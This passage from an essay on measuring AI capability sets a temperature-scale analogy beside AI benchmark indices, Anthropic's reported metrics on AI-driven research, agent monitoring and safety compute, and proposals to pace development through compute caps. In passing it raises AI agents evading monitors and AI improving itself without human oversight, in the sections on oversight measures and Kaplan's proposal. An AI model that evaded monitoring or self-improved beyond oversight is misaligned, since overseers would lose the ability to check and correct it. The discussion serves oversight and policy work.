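Scientists once had similar disagreements about temperature and resolved them, which encourages people who hope for a natural measure of AI. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Instrument makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer and divided the space between them into equal parts. But liquids expand unevenly. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol thermometer read about 44 and a water thermometer about 26, and nobody had a true temperature to check them against.

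In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress without relying on a theory of heat. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied their construction. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed well, even when he changed the density of the air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then found a theoretical definition. An ideal heat engine takes in heat $Q_1$ at temperature $T_1$ and releases heat $Q_2$ at a lower temperature $T_2$, with

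$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2}$$

This ratio is the same whatever substance the engine uses, so it defines a scale that doesn't depend on mercury, alcohol or air. Later experiments showed that a good air thermometer comes close to this scale.

Epoch AI anchors its scale to two models, which serve as fixed points of a kind. A stored copy of a model may be easier to reproduce than the boiling point of water, which changes with air pressure. But two fixed points set only a scale's zero and unit, so two scales that share them can disagree elsewhere. Mercury and water thermometers that agree at 0 and 100 differ by 24 degrees in the middle. Human performance is a less stable fixed point, since METR's contractors took far longer than the maintainers did on the same work.

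AI researchers could run a version of Regnault's test by dividing their benchmarks into two similar halves, building an index from each by the same method, and checking whether the two indexes agree on the size of each step as well as on the order of the models. Zhu's price index gives some reason to doubt that they would agree on size, since removing suspect benchmarks changed its growth rate much more than it changed the order of the models.

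A theory is harder to find. Lewis considers the scaling laws for pretraining loss fairly lawlike and wonders whether effective compute is a hint of an equivalent of the ideal engine. But Thomson's ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on the substance used, whereas the multiplier in effective compute depends on which older method researchers compare against, at what scale, and which result they match.

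Before they had a theory of temperature, scientists also knew more about it than AI researchers now know about capability. They knew that heat flows from the hotter of two bodies to the colder, and that two bodies each in thermal equilibrium with a third are in equilibrium with each other. They could therefore put bodies in a single order from cold to hot without a thermometer. AI models have no comparable order, since one can lead in mathematics while another leads in software engineering. AI researchers do have better experimental subjects than psychologists, because they can copy a model, reset it and disable parts of it. But Thomson's scale came more than a century after the first reliable thermometers, and governments want to regulate AI sooner than that.

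### Whether capability is one quantity

Perhaps there is no single quantity for a theory to describe. "Capability" may be a loose word for many abilities, as "fitness" is for strength, stamina and speed. People who take this view would replace the general question with specific ones, such as whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk. To answer that, they would look at attacks, insurance premiums, newly reported software flaws and tests of hacking ability. Lewis recommends this approach where possible. Each indicator is imperfect, but most people understand what it would mean for attacks to double.

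A list of specific questions leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet. General measures can provide some warning of those, since one number accounts for about three quarters of the variation in benchmark scores. A model that is far ahead in general will probably also do well on a test that doesn't exist yet.

The word "progress" also has some meaning in its general sense. Hardly anyone doubts that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, whose scores on Epoch AI's index are about a quarter of a point apart. Judgements like this rank some of the gaps between models as well as the models themselves. They give more information than a ranking of models alone, but not enough to say whether 2026 brought 1.5 times as much progress as 2025.

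### Several measures at once

Developers have begun to publish sets of measures for a stated purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic released three on how AI companies build new models: the share of its AI research that AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it uses its compute. The figures below come from 吕 (2026), *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai.

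| Measurement | Anthropic's figures |
|---|---|
| AI's share of research | AI led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February |
| Oversight of agents | About 30,000 agents at any time; monitors blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August |
| Use of compute | About 6% of research compute went to safety research in a sample week in July |

The first measurement uses a six-level scale proposed by Epoch AI. At level 3, AI and people collaborate. At level 4, a person sets a high-level goal, supervises the work and makes the final decisions, while AI does most of the rest. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, full autonomy. Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary between levels 3 and 4 is subjective. If other judges moved a tenth of the level 3 work up to level 4, the share at level 4 would rise from 26% to about 32%.

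The other two measures also need interpretation. The monitors blocked at least 20,000 decisions in August. If that number fell, agents might be behaving better or the monitors might be missing more. The share of compute for safety research doubles to about 12% if one counts only AI-driven research. Anthropic says that comparisons between laboratories would require common methods and outside checks. It plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

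Despite these difficulties, the measures capture something that general capability scores don't. Lorica argues that how much of the work of building models AI does, and how well people can monitor AI systems, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Kaplan also wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he proposed in December 2026 that developers track four things together: pretraining loss, the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

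Developers could set a limit on each measure and stop when a model crosses any of them, instead of merging the measures into one number. Of GPT-4.5 and o3, a loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's test would have stopped only GPT-4.5, and an AECI limit of 145 would have stopped only o3. Using both limits would have stopped both models, without anyone having to decide how many AECI points a given fall in loss is worth. Separate limits also make cheating harder, because a developer has to keep every measure within its limit. The drawback is more false alarms. If four measures each have an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 34%.

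### Measures for different purposes

A measure that works well for one purpose can be poor for another:

| Purpose | What matters most | Reasonable choices today |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Accurate predictions of later results | Epoch AI's index, time horizons |
| Regulation | An early figure that outsiders can check | Training compute as a filter, then tests for specific dangers |
| Purchasing | Similarity to the buyer's own work, and cost | The buyer's own trials, indices for a profession |
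| Limits on development | Little room to evade the limit without slowing down | Use of compute, or several limits together |

A forecaster can use a scale with no natural units if it improves the forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods by testing them on past data. Some predicted benchmark scores directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted an Elo rating or a common factor behind several benchmarks, and then converted it into a benchmark score.

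A regulator who sets a threshold doesn't need a scale with equal steps either, only a number that sorts models correctly above or below the threshold, year after year. But developers will respond to the threshold. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) argues that the usual tests are a poor basis for oversight because they come from the same competitive environment as the models, and developers can feed benchmark results back into training. Compute has an advantage here. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

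Buyers have the easiest task, since they can try current models on their own work and compare the cost of acceptable results. They don't need to know how these models compare with GPT-4.

Limits on development are the most demanding use of a capability measure. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified capability level, which requires measuring that level. Other proposals avoid this by limiting companies' activities instead of their models' capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. They require a definition of such work that slows progress when enforced, even if companies relabel their activities, and is simple enough for experts to agree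 on. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these conditions, but it would also restrict safety research and service to customers. They therefore propose a narrower definition and accept that it will sometimes count harmless work.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that independent auditors verify how companies divide their compute. In their example, a company uses 64% of it for research to improve capabilities. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Growth in total compute may explain why the delay isn't longer. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, 15% of next year's total equals 60% of this year's, almost as much as the 64% in the example. To keep slowing progress, the cap would have to tighten as total compute grows,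 or limit the number of operations instead of the share.
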